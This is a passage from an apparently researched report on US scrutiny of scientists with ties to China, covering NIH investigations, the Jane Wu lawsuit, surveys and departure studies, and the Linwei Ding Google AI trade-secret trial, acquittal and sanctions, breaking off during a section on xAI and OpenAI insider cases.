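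NIH both made the accusations and classified the results, and its categories do not separate deliberate concealment from mistakes. A serious violation, as NIH uses the term, is not a finding that anyone stole anything. About three-quarters of the 273 scientists had identified themselves as Asian, and China was the country of concern in 89% of cases. Valdez and colleagues call the proportion of Asian scientists unsurprising, given how China recruits. They may be right, but half the cases began when NIH staff noticed discrepancies between grant documents and published work, and what staff find this way depends on whose papers they choose to read.

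The National Science Foundation, which supports most non-medical science, also suspended 24 grants and ended 16 between 2019 and October 2023 after inquiries into foreign affiliations, most of them Chinese, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025).

### Jane Wu and Northwestern University

Jane Wu, a neuroscientist, moved from Shanghai to Stanford for her doctorate in 1986, became a US citizen in 2000 and joined Northwestern University's medical school in Chicago in 2005. The most detailed account of what happened to her there is the complaint in *Estate of Dr. Jane Wu v. Northwestern University* (2025), a lawsuit her daughter, Elizabeth Rao, brought as executor. No court has yet tested its allegations.

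The estate alleges that two deans summoned Wu in January 2019 and asked her to describe her activities in China, all of which the university had already approved. She wrote several statements and agreed to a search of her computers and emails. In 2020 a Northwestern official told her that NIH now wanted openness "far beyond what has been the standard practice prior to 2018". That October the university barred her from applying for new grants and began transferring her existing ones to two white male colleagues, who agreed in writing that the arrangement was temporary. The estate counts six grants. According to the dates in its complaint, three started after the inquiry opened, so NIH seems to have kept funding her work while it investigated her.

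*Family sues after researcher's death, alleging university's probe led to suicide* (Feng, 2026) reports that NIH cleared Wu in 2023, though the agency would not comment. Northwestern did not give her back the grants. It cut her salary, citing a lack of research during the years it had kept her out of her lab, and in May 2024 it told her she would lose the lab too. Northwestern accused her of barricading herself inside. On 23 May, university and city police removed her, in handcuffs according to the estate, and she was committed to the psychiatric ward of Northwestern Memorial Hospital. The hospital released her in June, the day after her deadlines for new grants passed. She died by suicide on 10 July 2024, aged 60.

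Northwestern "vehemently denies" that it discriminated against Wu or that its actions contributed to her death. In February 2026 more than 1,000 academics signed a letter calling on it to apologise. A judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit around the start of March, Ogburn and Wu reported in a campus newsletter. On 16 July Judge Jonathan Clark Green let eight of nine counts proceed, including false imprisonment, medical malpractice and discrimination based on national origin, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss in Dr. Jane Ying Wu* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

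The estate blames the China Initiative, but its most serious allegations concern what Northwestern did after NIH had finished its investigation. It contrasts Northwestern with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Case Western Reserve and the University of California San Diego, which it says helped professors under investigation keep their labs and staff. If so, much of the harm that followed an email from NIH depended on how the employer responded. The complaint is less reliable on the wider history. In it, the estate claims that no conviction for espionage or theft of intellectual property had stood by February 2022, but juries had already convicted Xu Yanjun and Shannon You by then.

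### What scientists told the surveys

Far more scientists were never investigated, and the best-known evidence about them is a survey from 2021–22. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 42% were afraid to conduct research, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had ever won a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

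The most quoted result is that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. That figure combines the 51% who said they felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure.

Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample because no national list of scientists of Chinese origin exists. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to the arrest of the engineer Gang Chen, distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations. Nobody knows how many people saw it but did not respond. The researchers warn that people who felt the Initiative had harmed them were more likely to reply, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both problems would exaggerate the damage. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of the sample but only 18% of a comparable group in census data, and they were more fearful than mathematicians and physical scientists.

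Two surveys from 2021 had similar results. At five universities, 59% of 295 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations said they did not feel safe. In a national survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, 42% of scientists with Chinese surnames said that FBI investigations or the Initiative had affected their plans to stay. The national survey was better designed, because it went to every scientist with a Chinese surname at 83 universities, but only 6.8% of everyone invited replied. The three surveys agree, so it is hard to dismiss the fear as the invention of one advocacy group, but all three are biased toward worried people, who had more reason to reply.

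Scientists who think about leaving may never do so, and there is less evidence about what they actually did. Xie and colleagues cite a 28% fall in applications by Asian American scientists to the National Science Foundation between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all applicants, but most of that period came before the Initiative.

### What happened to their research

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues measured scientists' output rather than their opinions. They compared 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with partners in other foreign countries. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year in which the NIH inquiries could have affected their output. If the two groups had moved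 in parallel before 2019 and the China collaborators then fell behind, the inquiries might be the reason.

The number of biomedical papers by scientists with Chinese partners fell by about 2% relative to the other group, and citations of those papers fell by about 10%. Before the inquiries, each scientist with Chinese partners published about six such papers a year, so a 2% drop is roughly one paper every eight years. The loss of citations is more serious, but Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had become less important or other researchers had become reluctant to cite it.

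The two groups had followed similar trends until 2018. By July 2021 only 214 scientists were known to have been investigated, fewer than 1% of the number in the first group, so nearly all the effect must have come from people who were never accused. Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this happened. Several no longer started projects with Chinese partners because any mistake in reporting them could bring scrutiny. They lost access to laboratories, equipment and graduate students, and some had to change their subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) have since studied such changes in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*.

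The study sorted scientists by their collaborators, not their origin, though it is often cited as evidence of harm to Chinese American scientists. Only 28.5% of the group with Chinese partners were of Asian heritage, judging by surnames. Overall, citations fell about as much for Asian scientists as for the rest, but they fell more for Asian scientists on papers with NIH funding and on papers with Chinese funding. Citations therefore fell for scientists with ties to China whatever their origin, and people of Chinese origin were more likely to have such ties.

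### How many left

According to a widely repeated figure, about 900 Chinese-born scientists left the United States in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives the exact 2021 number as 2,621 and credits the version of the survey paper that Xie and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. The departure counts come from that paper's analysis of a database of publications, not from its survey.

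The researchers searched the database for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames whose first paper gave an American address. They counted an author as having left if all of that author's later papers came from abroad, and dated the departure to the first paper after the last American one. Calling these scientists "Chinese-born" is wrong, since a surname does not show where someone was born. The method also does not distinguish a doctoral student who published once in Michigan and went home as planned from a professor who gave up a chair.

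The 2,621 went to every country, and about two-thirds of them to mainland China or Hong Kong. A smaller figure, of at least 1,400 scientists who moved to Chinese institutions in 2021, comes from the same project; Kinling Lo reported it in the *South China Morning Post* in 2022. The preprint that Xie and colleagues released that year gives moves to China by year and field, which add up as follows:

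| Year | Moves from the US to China | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 875 | +160 |
| 2017 | 914 | +39 |
| 2018 | 1,062 | +148 |
| 2019 | 1,173 | +111 |
| 2020 | 1,215 | +42 |
| 2021 | 1,490 | +275 |

Xie and colleagues write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. It did in absolute numbers, though nearly two-thirds of the increase came in 2021. Percentage growth slowed slightly, from about 14% a year between 2010 and 2018 to about 12% a year after the Initiative began. The Stanford brief reports that departures to all countries rose by 75% after 2018. If that figure uses 2018 as its baseline, departures did accelerate, though the acceleration is less clear among people who went to China. Moves to China in engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, rose from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021.

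Song-Chun Zhu, one of the most prominent AI researchers to leave the United States, ran a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. An article popular on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him home.

### Other reasons to leave, or to publish less

China was trying to bring scientists back long before 2018. It introduced recruitment programmes from 2006, and its universities can now offer money, status and capable assistants. More than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the share is about 83%, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions. Such a gradual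 decline is at least as consistent with steadily improving Chinese offers as with a sudden fright. Chinese enrolment on US doctoral programmes began to fall in 2015, three years before the Initiative, according to ITIF’s (2024) summary of work by Robert Flynn and others.

Senior scientists have also kept leaving the US since the Initiative closed. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent scientists who had already taken jobs in China that year. Supporters of the Initiative can cite this as evidence that it was never the main cause of the departures, though opponents can reply that the scrutiny continued under other names.

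Hostility outside the laboratory is another cause. When asked why they felt unsafe, respondents to Xie's survey named anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%), and 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Those who had been insulted were more likely to consider leaving. Respondents who feared doing research were also more likely to want to leave, even after the researchers accounted for insults. But the same questionnaire measured both the fear and the wish to leave, and an unhappy person may answer every question more negatively.

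The pandemic's effects are the hardest to separate from those of the investigations, because it began little more than a year after the Initiative. It delayed some moves and may have hastened others. Jia and colleagues dealt with this problem better than the surveys could. Both groups they compared lived through the pandemic, the gap between them opened in 2019, and leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference. The fall was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the pandemic would not explain. But it was larger still in fields with more US–China collaboration, and China's closed borders would have hurt those fields most even without the NIH investigations. The restrictions that Washington placed in 2020 on visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers would also have hurt those fields most. Citations are imprecise evidence on timing, too, since a paper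 from 2019 collects many of its citations in later years.

Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman also found that research ties between the United States and China began to weaken in 2018. There is good evidence that political pressure reduced collaboration and made the work of the scientists involved less influential. The evidence is much weaker that the China Initiative itself, rather than NIH investigations, the pandemic or job offers in China, caused a particular number of scientists to leave the United States.

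People also disagree about how much the United States loses when these scientists leave. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that the return of senior scientists to China may not be the disaster for American interests that many people imagine.

### Disclosure rules for everyone

Few people on either side of the debate think scientists should be free to hide a second employer. Steven Pei, a Houston physicist who had chaired the advocacy group United Chinese Americans, told Defense One that "the Chinese government overreached and the American government overreacted". The practical question is whether funders can find hidden contracts without treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

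One answer is to write down what applicants must disclose and apply the same rules to everyone, whatever country is involved. In 2021 federal agencies still had differing requirements, and an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that universities often had no idea what to look for. Clear rules would help with the fear that scientists mention most, which is legal liability for mistakes on forms. Of the 445 respondents in Xie's survey who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% had this fear, while 66% worried that Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Disclosure inquiries themselves seem to do less harm. About 42% of all respondents had received such inquiries from their own university in the previous two years, and once the researchers allowed for people's fears, this group was no more likely than others to want to leave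 or to avoid grants.

NIH has moved some way towards this position. *Pandora's Box* records that Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged in a statement that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which had worked with NIH on the statement, said that written policies reduce racial bias. Other scientists thought the statement did not go far enough.

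Rules that apply to all scientists would also serve security better than a search for Chinese names. Any of these rules would have required Lieber to disclose his contract in Wuhan, and 53 of the 273 scientists in NIH's cases were white. But staff could still enforce the rules selectively. If they check only the publications of people with Chinese co-authors, they will find only undeclared links to China. Checking a random sample of all grant holders would avoid that and give NIH its first estimate of how often scientists with no connection to China omit information from their forms.

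## United States v. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer

Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand of Google's documents into a private account, and his work laptop's logs recorded the copying. Most of the scientists in the failed China Initiative cases, by contrast, were accused of leaving information off a form. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, giving the Justice Department its first such convictions over AI technology. In August the trial judge overturned those convictions, leaving Ding guilty only of theft.

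### From a notes app to a private account

Ding, whom colleagues knew as Leon, moved from China to California at 23, earned a master's degree and worked for two American chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. He was a mid-level engineer working on clustering, which means linking thousands of AI chips to train a single model. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, followed the trial and published the fullest account of what he did next.

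Ding's job gave him access to internal documents about Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units, and the Nvidia processors it also uses. He copied text and screenshots from Moma, the company's confidential intranet, into the Notes app on his work MacBook. He had kept notes there since his first day, including a summary of a self-help book. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a folder in his personal Google Drive account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors later called 55 of them trade secrets. The uploads they charged as theft continued until April 2023.

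By the time of the first upload, Ding had been looking for work in China for almost two years. A recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience with graphics processors, and another worried that engineers used to Google's specialised systems might struggle elsewhere. In early May 2022 he spoke by video to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on encryption and data security. Its private backers included the payments company Ant Group. In June Rongshu offered to make Ding chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He accepted and kept his job at Google.

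That August, Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Moma and would tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said it would be better to talk once he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not after they left the job. His answer was close to the legal distinction between an employer's secrets and an employee's skills. It also showed that, three months after he began uploading the documents, he knew they were restricted.

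### The start-up and its pitch

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yuan and Ding planned a supercomputer for training large language models. They called the project Zhisuan, "smart computing", and sought $5 million to $8 million from private investors. In April 2023 they met three of China's best-known venture capital firms, and all three declined. One wanted more technical detail. Ding left Rongshu at the end of the month and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that pays $300,000 for 7% of each company it accepts.

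According to prosecutors, Ding cheated to get into MiraclePlus. He sent it a video of himself presenting technology that Google had built. He named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address he had created in the man's name. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, Ding downloaded a program that disguises the user's voice. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him.

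Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023 and began looking for partners. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and officials from a government development zone in Chongqing. His company and a university institute in Sichuan agreed to apply jointly for national and local research projects. At MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing that November, he presented slides that described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of AI processors. In them, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. His prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and a think tank belonging to the industry ministry.

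Around the start of December, Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. When the Justice Department announced the espionage charges in 2025, it quoted his promise to give China computing power "on par with the international level". It also cited a presentation to his employees about national policies that favoured a Chinese AI industry.

### Why Google's monitoring missed him

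Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and Fuller noticed that he was sitting in a dark room. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case. Ding then downloaded the stolen documents to his personal laptop, less than two weeks before he resigned.

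Google's WebProtect software was supposed to flag uploads of company material. It relied partly on context, such as who had written a document and which internal folder it came from. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed this context. A PDF made from a personal note looked like something Ding had written himself, without the signs of origin that a file taken directly from Moma would have carried.

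The amount of activity Google logs also made the uploads hard to find. Every day, its logs capture about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records 6 million events. Flagging even one in a thousand of those events would have given staff 6,000 alerts to examine each day.

Google could have spotted other clues without new software. Ding had left his badge with an intern and asked her to swipe it at the office occasionally while he was away. His laptop's network address showed that he was in China, but nobody compared it with the badge records. The intern testified that she had not known he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped each other's badges after Google began requiring people to return to the office.

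Ding flew back to California in late December and resigned on the 26th. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On the night of the 28th, someone outside Google, whose identity is still unknown, told the company about his Demo Day presentation. Google suspended his network access within an hour. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, deleted thousands of PDF files and the voice-changing program from his work laptop, and left after Google locked the machine remotely.

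Google collected the laptop on 4 January and called the FBI the next day. On 6 January, the day before Ding's flight, at least 18 officers broke down his door, handcuffed him at gunpoint, searched the house and seized his passport. Two agents then took him away in a police car and interviewed him without reading him his rights. Agents arrested him that March, and the judge later barred prosecutors from using the January interview.

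Google's staff found only a small part of the loss and closed their inquiry, so The Next Web is too generous in crediting the company with detecting it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". FDD (2026), a Washington security think tank, is kinder, noting that investigators got enough evidence for espionage charges from Google's logs. The two assessments are compatible, because Google could use the logs to reconstruct the theft once it knew whom to look at.

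### How much he took

Reports of the case give very different totals. Most of them count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 66 files | Uploads that Google noticed in early December 2023 |
| More than 500 files | Uploads alleged in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Unique files alleged in the second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors said Ding transferred |
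| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 7 categories | The groups into which prosecutors sorted the 105 documents |

Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) repeats the totals of 500 and 1,000 files. These are minimums, so they do not contradict the 1,255 in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that about one document in twelve was a trade secret. The others still helped to show a pattern of copying, but a headline about 14,000 stolen pages overstates how much prosecutors set out to prove was secret.

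The charges treated each of the seven categories as a trade secret, although both sides sometimes spoke of "105 trade secrets". The categories covered the design of Google's chips, the software that makes them work together and a custom network card. Each category produced one count of theft and one of economic espionage, for 14 in all. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) lists only four theft counts and no espionage counts, although Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* says that the first indictment had seven theft counts. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment*, which went to trial, added the other ten counts.

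### The trial

The trial took 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that Ding's crime was taking technology that was not his, building a business on it and offering the same technology to a foreign government. He told the jury that it was no crime to start a company in China, or even to want China to succeed. The Justice Department said afterwards that the evidence showed Ding meant to benefit two bodies controlled by the Chinese government, by helping one with an AI supercomputer and developing custom chips with the other.

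Prosecutors tied the copying to Ding's career. In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman said Ding uploaded more documents whenever potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That pattern cannot explain the first uploads, because nearly half the documents were in his account by the end of July 2022 and the meetings with venture capital firms came the following April. His job talks with Rongshu fit the timing of the early uploads much better.

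The first of the defence's two main arguments was that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, some of the information was already in published patents, and Ding's lawyers called the company's labelling system incoherent. These were real weaknesses, though security need not be perfect to count as reasonable.

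The defence's second argument was that Ding had done nothing with the documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The defence described them as personal notes to help him remember his work. A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents.

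Both statutes cover unauthorised copying, so a person can be guilty of stealing a secret without passing it on. The lack of any transfer matters more as evidence of Ding's intent. Someone working for a foreign state would probably have sent it something in 19 months, though a founder saving material for his own company might well have waited until he moved. Prosecutors also did not have to show that Ding could rebuild the whole system. Their experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", which is a plausible reason for a start-up to want them even if Novak was right.

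The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January. It deliberated for about three hours, or less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents that the verdict form asked it to consider as possible stolen trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google thanked the jury and that Fondo said he respected the verdict but disagreed with it. FDD suggested that the conviction might be a turning point for Chinese economic espionage cases, which often fail because it is hard to prove that a defendant meant to benefit Beijing.

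### The acquittal of 20 August

Ding's lawyers asked in February for an acquittal or a new trial. They also claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June, Law360 reported. Later that month he refused to overturn the theft convictions but postponed his decision on the question of intent to benefit the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

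A judge considering an acquittal after a guilty verdict must, as in Anming Hu's case, read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, leave it to the jury to decide which witnesses to believe, and draw every reasonable inference in support of the verdict. The convictions stand if any rational jury could have found each element proved beyond reasonable doubt. Chhabria ruled that the espionage convictions failed even this test, which favours the government. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element, as quoted by Miller (2026) in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*.

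The main difficulty with the economic espionage charges was timing. A person commits economic espionage only if, at the time of the theft, they intend or know that it will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but nearly all their evidence about the Chinese state came from later in 2023.

| Period | Google's documents | Dealings in China |
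|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600, including 55 alleged secrets | Negotiates a job with Rongshu, a private company |
| August 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the rest of the alleged secrets | Plans a supercomputer with Rongshu's chairman; meets private investors |
| September to November 2023 | No upload charged as theft | Meets state-owned and government bodies; joins Demo Day |
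| December 2023 | Downloads the documents to his own laptop | Applies to the Shanghai talent programme |

At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Boome, for the prosecution, argued that a jury could find Ding had planned from as early as May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. Priedeman, also for the prosecution, argued that the December download was part of the same continuing crime as the uploads, which would have made the crime overlap in time with the evidence of intent. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete once Ding had uploaded the files, and that prosecutors had never told the jury he stole anything in December. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

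Chhabria also found the later evidence weak in itself. According to MLex, he saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, Ding had decided by late 2023 that the state might be a source of money. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the defence lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown argue more broadly that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he intended to help a foreign government, since a man who moves from one failed pitch to the next is unlikely to have had a settled plan to serve a state.

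### Was the jury entitled to convict?

The evidence arguably supported a conviction. Juries often have to infer intent from later conduct. If a man takes designs in April and offers to build the same thing for state bodies in October, a juror may reasonably suspect that he already had such customers in mind when he took them. By February 2023 Ding was planning a supercomputer for training AI models in China, where the government was promoting such computing. Knowledge is enough for a conviction, and a founder who expects to sell to state enterprises knows they will benefit from the product, even if he cares only about the money.

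Chhabria himself had ruled in 2025 that a foreign government need not sponsor or coordinate a theft. On that reading, Ding could be convicted even though he had no handler and sent nothing to an official.

The evidence in this case is weakest for the period before April 2023. The reported trial evidence includes no message from that period about selling to the state. Rongshu was a private company with private backers, and the investors Ding met in April were venture capital firms. Ding had been uploading documents for about nine months before the supercomputer plan existed. A juror could guess that he already expected government customers, but the prosecution had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. On the facts reported, Chhabria was probably right about the uploads.

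The December download is much stronger evidence for the government. By then Ding had courted state-owned companies, was seeking a Chinese government grant, and was about to move to Beijing. But a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that prosecutors never presented to the jury. If Chhabria described the trial correctly, prosecutors lost partly because of how they presented their case, and in a future case they could charge a late download as a separate theft. They would still have to show that the defendant expected the stolen secrets to benefit the state, and Chhabria doubted that Ding's dealings showed this.

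One of Ding's lawyers told Reuters he was gratified by the ruling. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. The Next Web wrote that without the espionage counts this was a "serious but ordinary" theft case, and that the ruling did not vindicate Ding.

### The sentence, and Anthony Levandowski's

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years. He also ordered restitution of a little under $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. The lower figure is somewhat more likely to be right, because Miller covers the case for a specialist legal news service and published within hours of the hearing.

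Receiving a sentence one day short of a year may matter more to Ding than the fine, because he is a permanent resident, not a citizen. Immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. The shorter sentence may spare him this, though he could still lose his residence on other grounds. It also leaves him unable to earn time off for good conduct, which is available to federal prisoners only on sentences longer than a year.

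Another engineer was prosecuted for stealing from Google before Ding. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on its self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, concerning a document that tracked the project's progress. In August 2020 a judge in the same federal district as Ding's case sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Google about $757,000. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun his sentence.

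Levandowski's case bears on the complaint that prosecutors treat Chinese defendants differently. In April 2025 Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have prosecuted Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He may have been right about the espionage charges. But the government had already prosecuted Levandowski, also a Google engineer, for theft that benefited an American company, so the theft charges against Ding need no special explanation. Ding also received the shorter sentence, although he was guilty on seven counts and had not entered a guilty plea, which usually earns a reduction. Two cases cannot settle whether courts are even-handed, especially since Levandowski was far more senior and his new company was worth much more than Ding's. They do suggest that an engineer who steals from an American technology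 company can realistically expect about a year to a year and a half in prison, and that the maximum penalties in press releases are a poor guide to actual sentences.

### Sanctions on the company and its backers

On 19 October, before an appeals court had ruled, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on the investment firm MiraclePlus (Qiji Chuangtan in Chinese), two venture funds it manages, and a company owned by one of the funds, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

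The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It requires the president to penalise foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, or who give significant support to such a theft. The theft must threaten US national security, foreign policy or the economy, but the law requires neither proof of a connection to a foreign government nor a jury trial. The first sanctions under the law came in February 2026. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the targets as a Russian broker, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

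The act applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023. By then Ding had uploaded at least 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors called secret. The State Department therefore had to rely on the uploads of early 2023 or on the download that December. After the trial, Chhabria refused to let prosecutors treat that download as a theft.

The department penalised MiraclePlus for giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes, that is not a finding that MiraclePlus took anything from Google. The trial evidence suggests MiraclePlus was partly a victim, since prosecutors said Ding had deceived it with the video and the false referee. But its managers watched him offer to replicate Google's platform, which gave them reason to ask where the technology came from, and its published summary of the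 event advertised his work at Google.

Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. EconoTimes also reports restrictions on banking and foreign exchange, and a freeze on assets under US jurisdiction. The freeze is doubtful, because China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the Treasury put the five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is for penalties short of a freeze. A licence allows people to wind down their dealings with the MiraclePlus entities until 19 January 2027, but it does not cover Zhisuan. The sanctions may hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, a tiny company whose founder faced prison. As an incubator, MiraclePlus depends on investors and on its reputation with founders who hope to raise money abroad.

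China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The same report says that the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing against his theft convictions.

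Prosecutors normally cannot appeal against an acquittal, because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted Ding. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Chhabria, it can restore the espionage verdicts without another trial, and Chhabria would then have to sentence Ding again.

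## Two cases not tied to China: xAI's former engineer and the OpenAI recording device

Ding looked for money and customers in China. In two other prominent cases against insiders at frontier labs, neither the companies nor the prosecutors have alleged that China stood to benefit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking secrets before a planned move to its American rival OpenAI. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in one of its conference rooms. As of early December 2026, no court had convicted either man of a crime.

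### What xAI says Li took

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its chatbot, Grok. The allegations against him come from a complaint xAI filed in federal court in San Francisco on 28 August 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises.

According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of company shares on 23 and 25 July, and copied trade secrets onto his own devices on the day of the second sale. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs and demanded the data back. In meetings on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal lawyer present, Li admitted the theft and wrote a confession by hand. He then gave xAI his devices and permission to search them.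 But xAI says that he had changed the password to an important account on the day it confronted him, and that it later found other accounts he had not disclosed.

A handwritten admission made with a lawyer present would be strong evidence that Li copied the files, but it would not settle whether they were trade secrets. The share sales are weaker evidence, because an employee about to leave a private company has an ordinary reason to sell shares while he can, and xAI had approved the sale. xAI's claim that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars is a plaintiff's estimate that nobody has tested at trial.

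xAI found the copying 17 days after it allegedly happened, whereas Ding had been uploading Google's documents for more than a year and a half before anyone there noticed. But Li had already resigned two weeks earlier, so even this faster check came too late to stop the files from leaving. The job at OpenAI came to nothing, and OpenAI has said throughout that Li never worked there.

### Silence in one case, evidence in another

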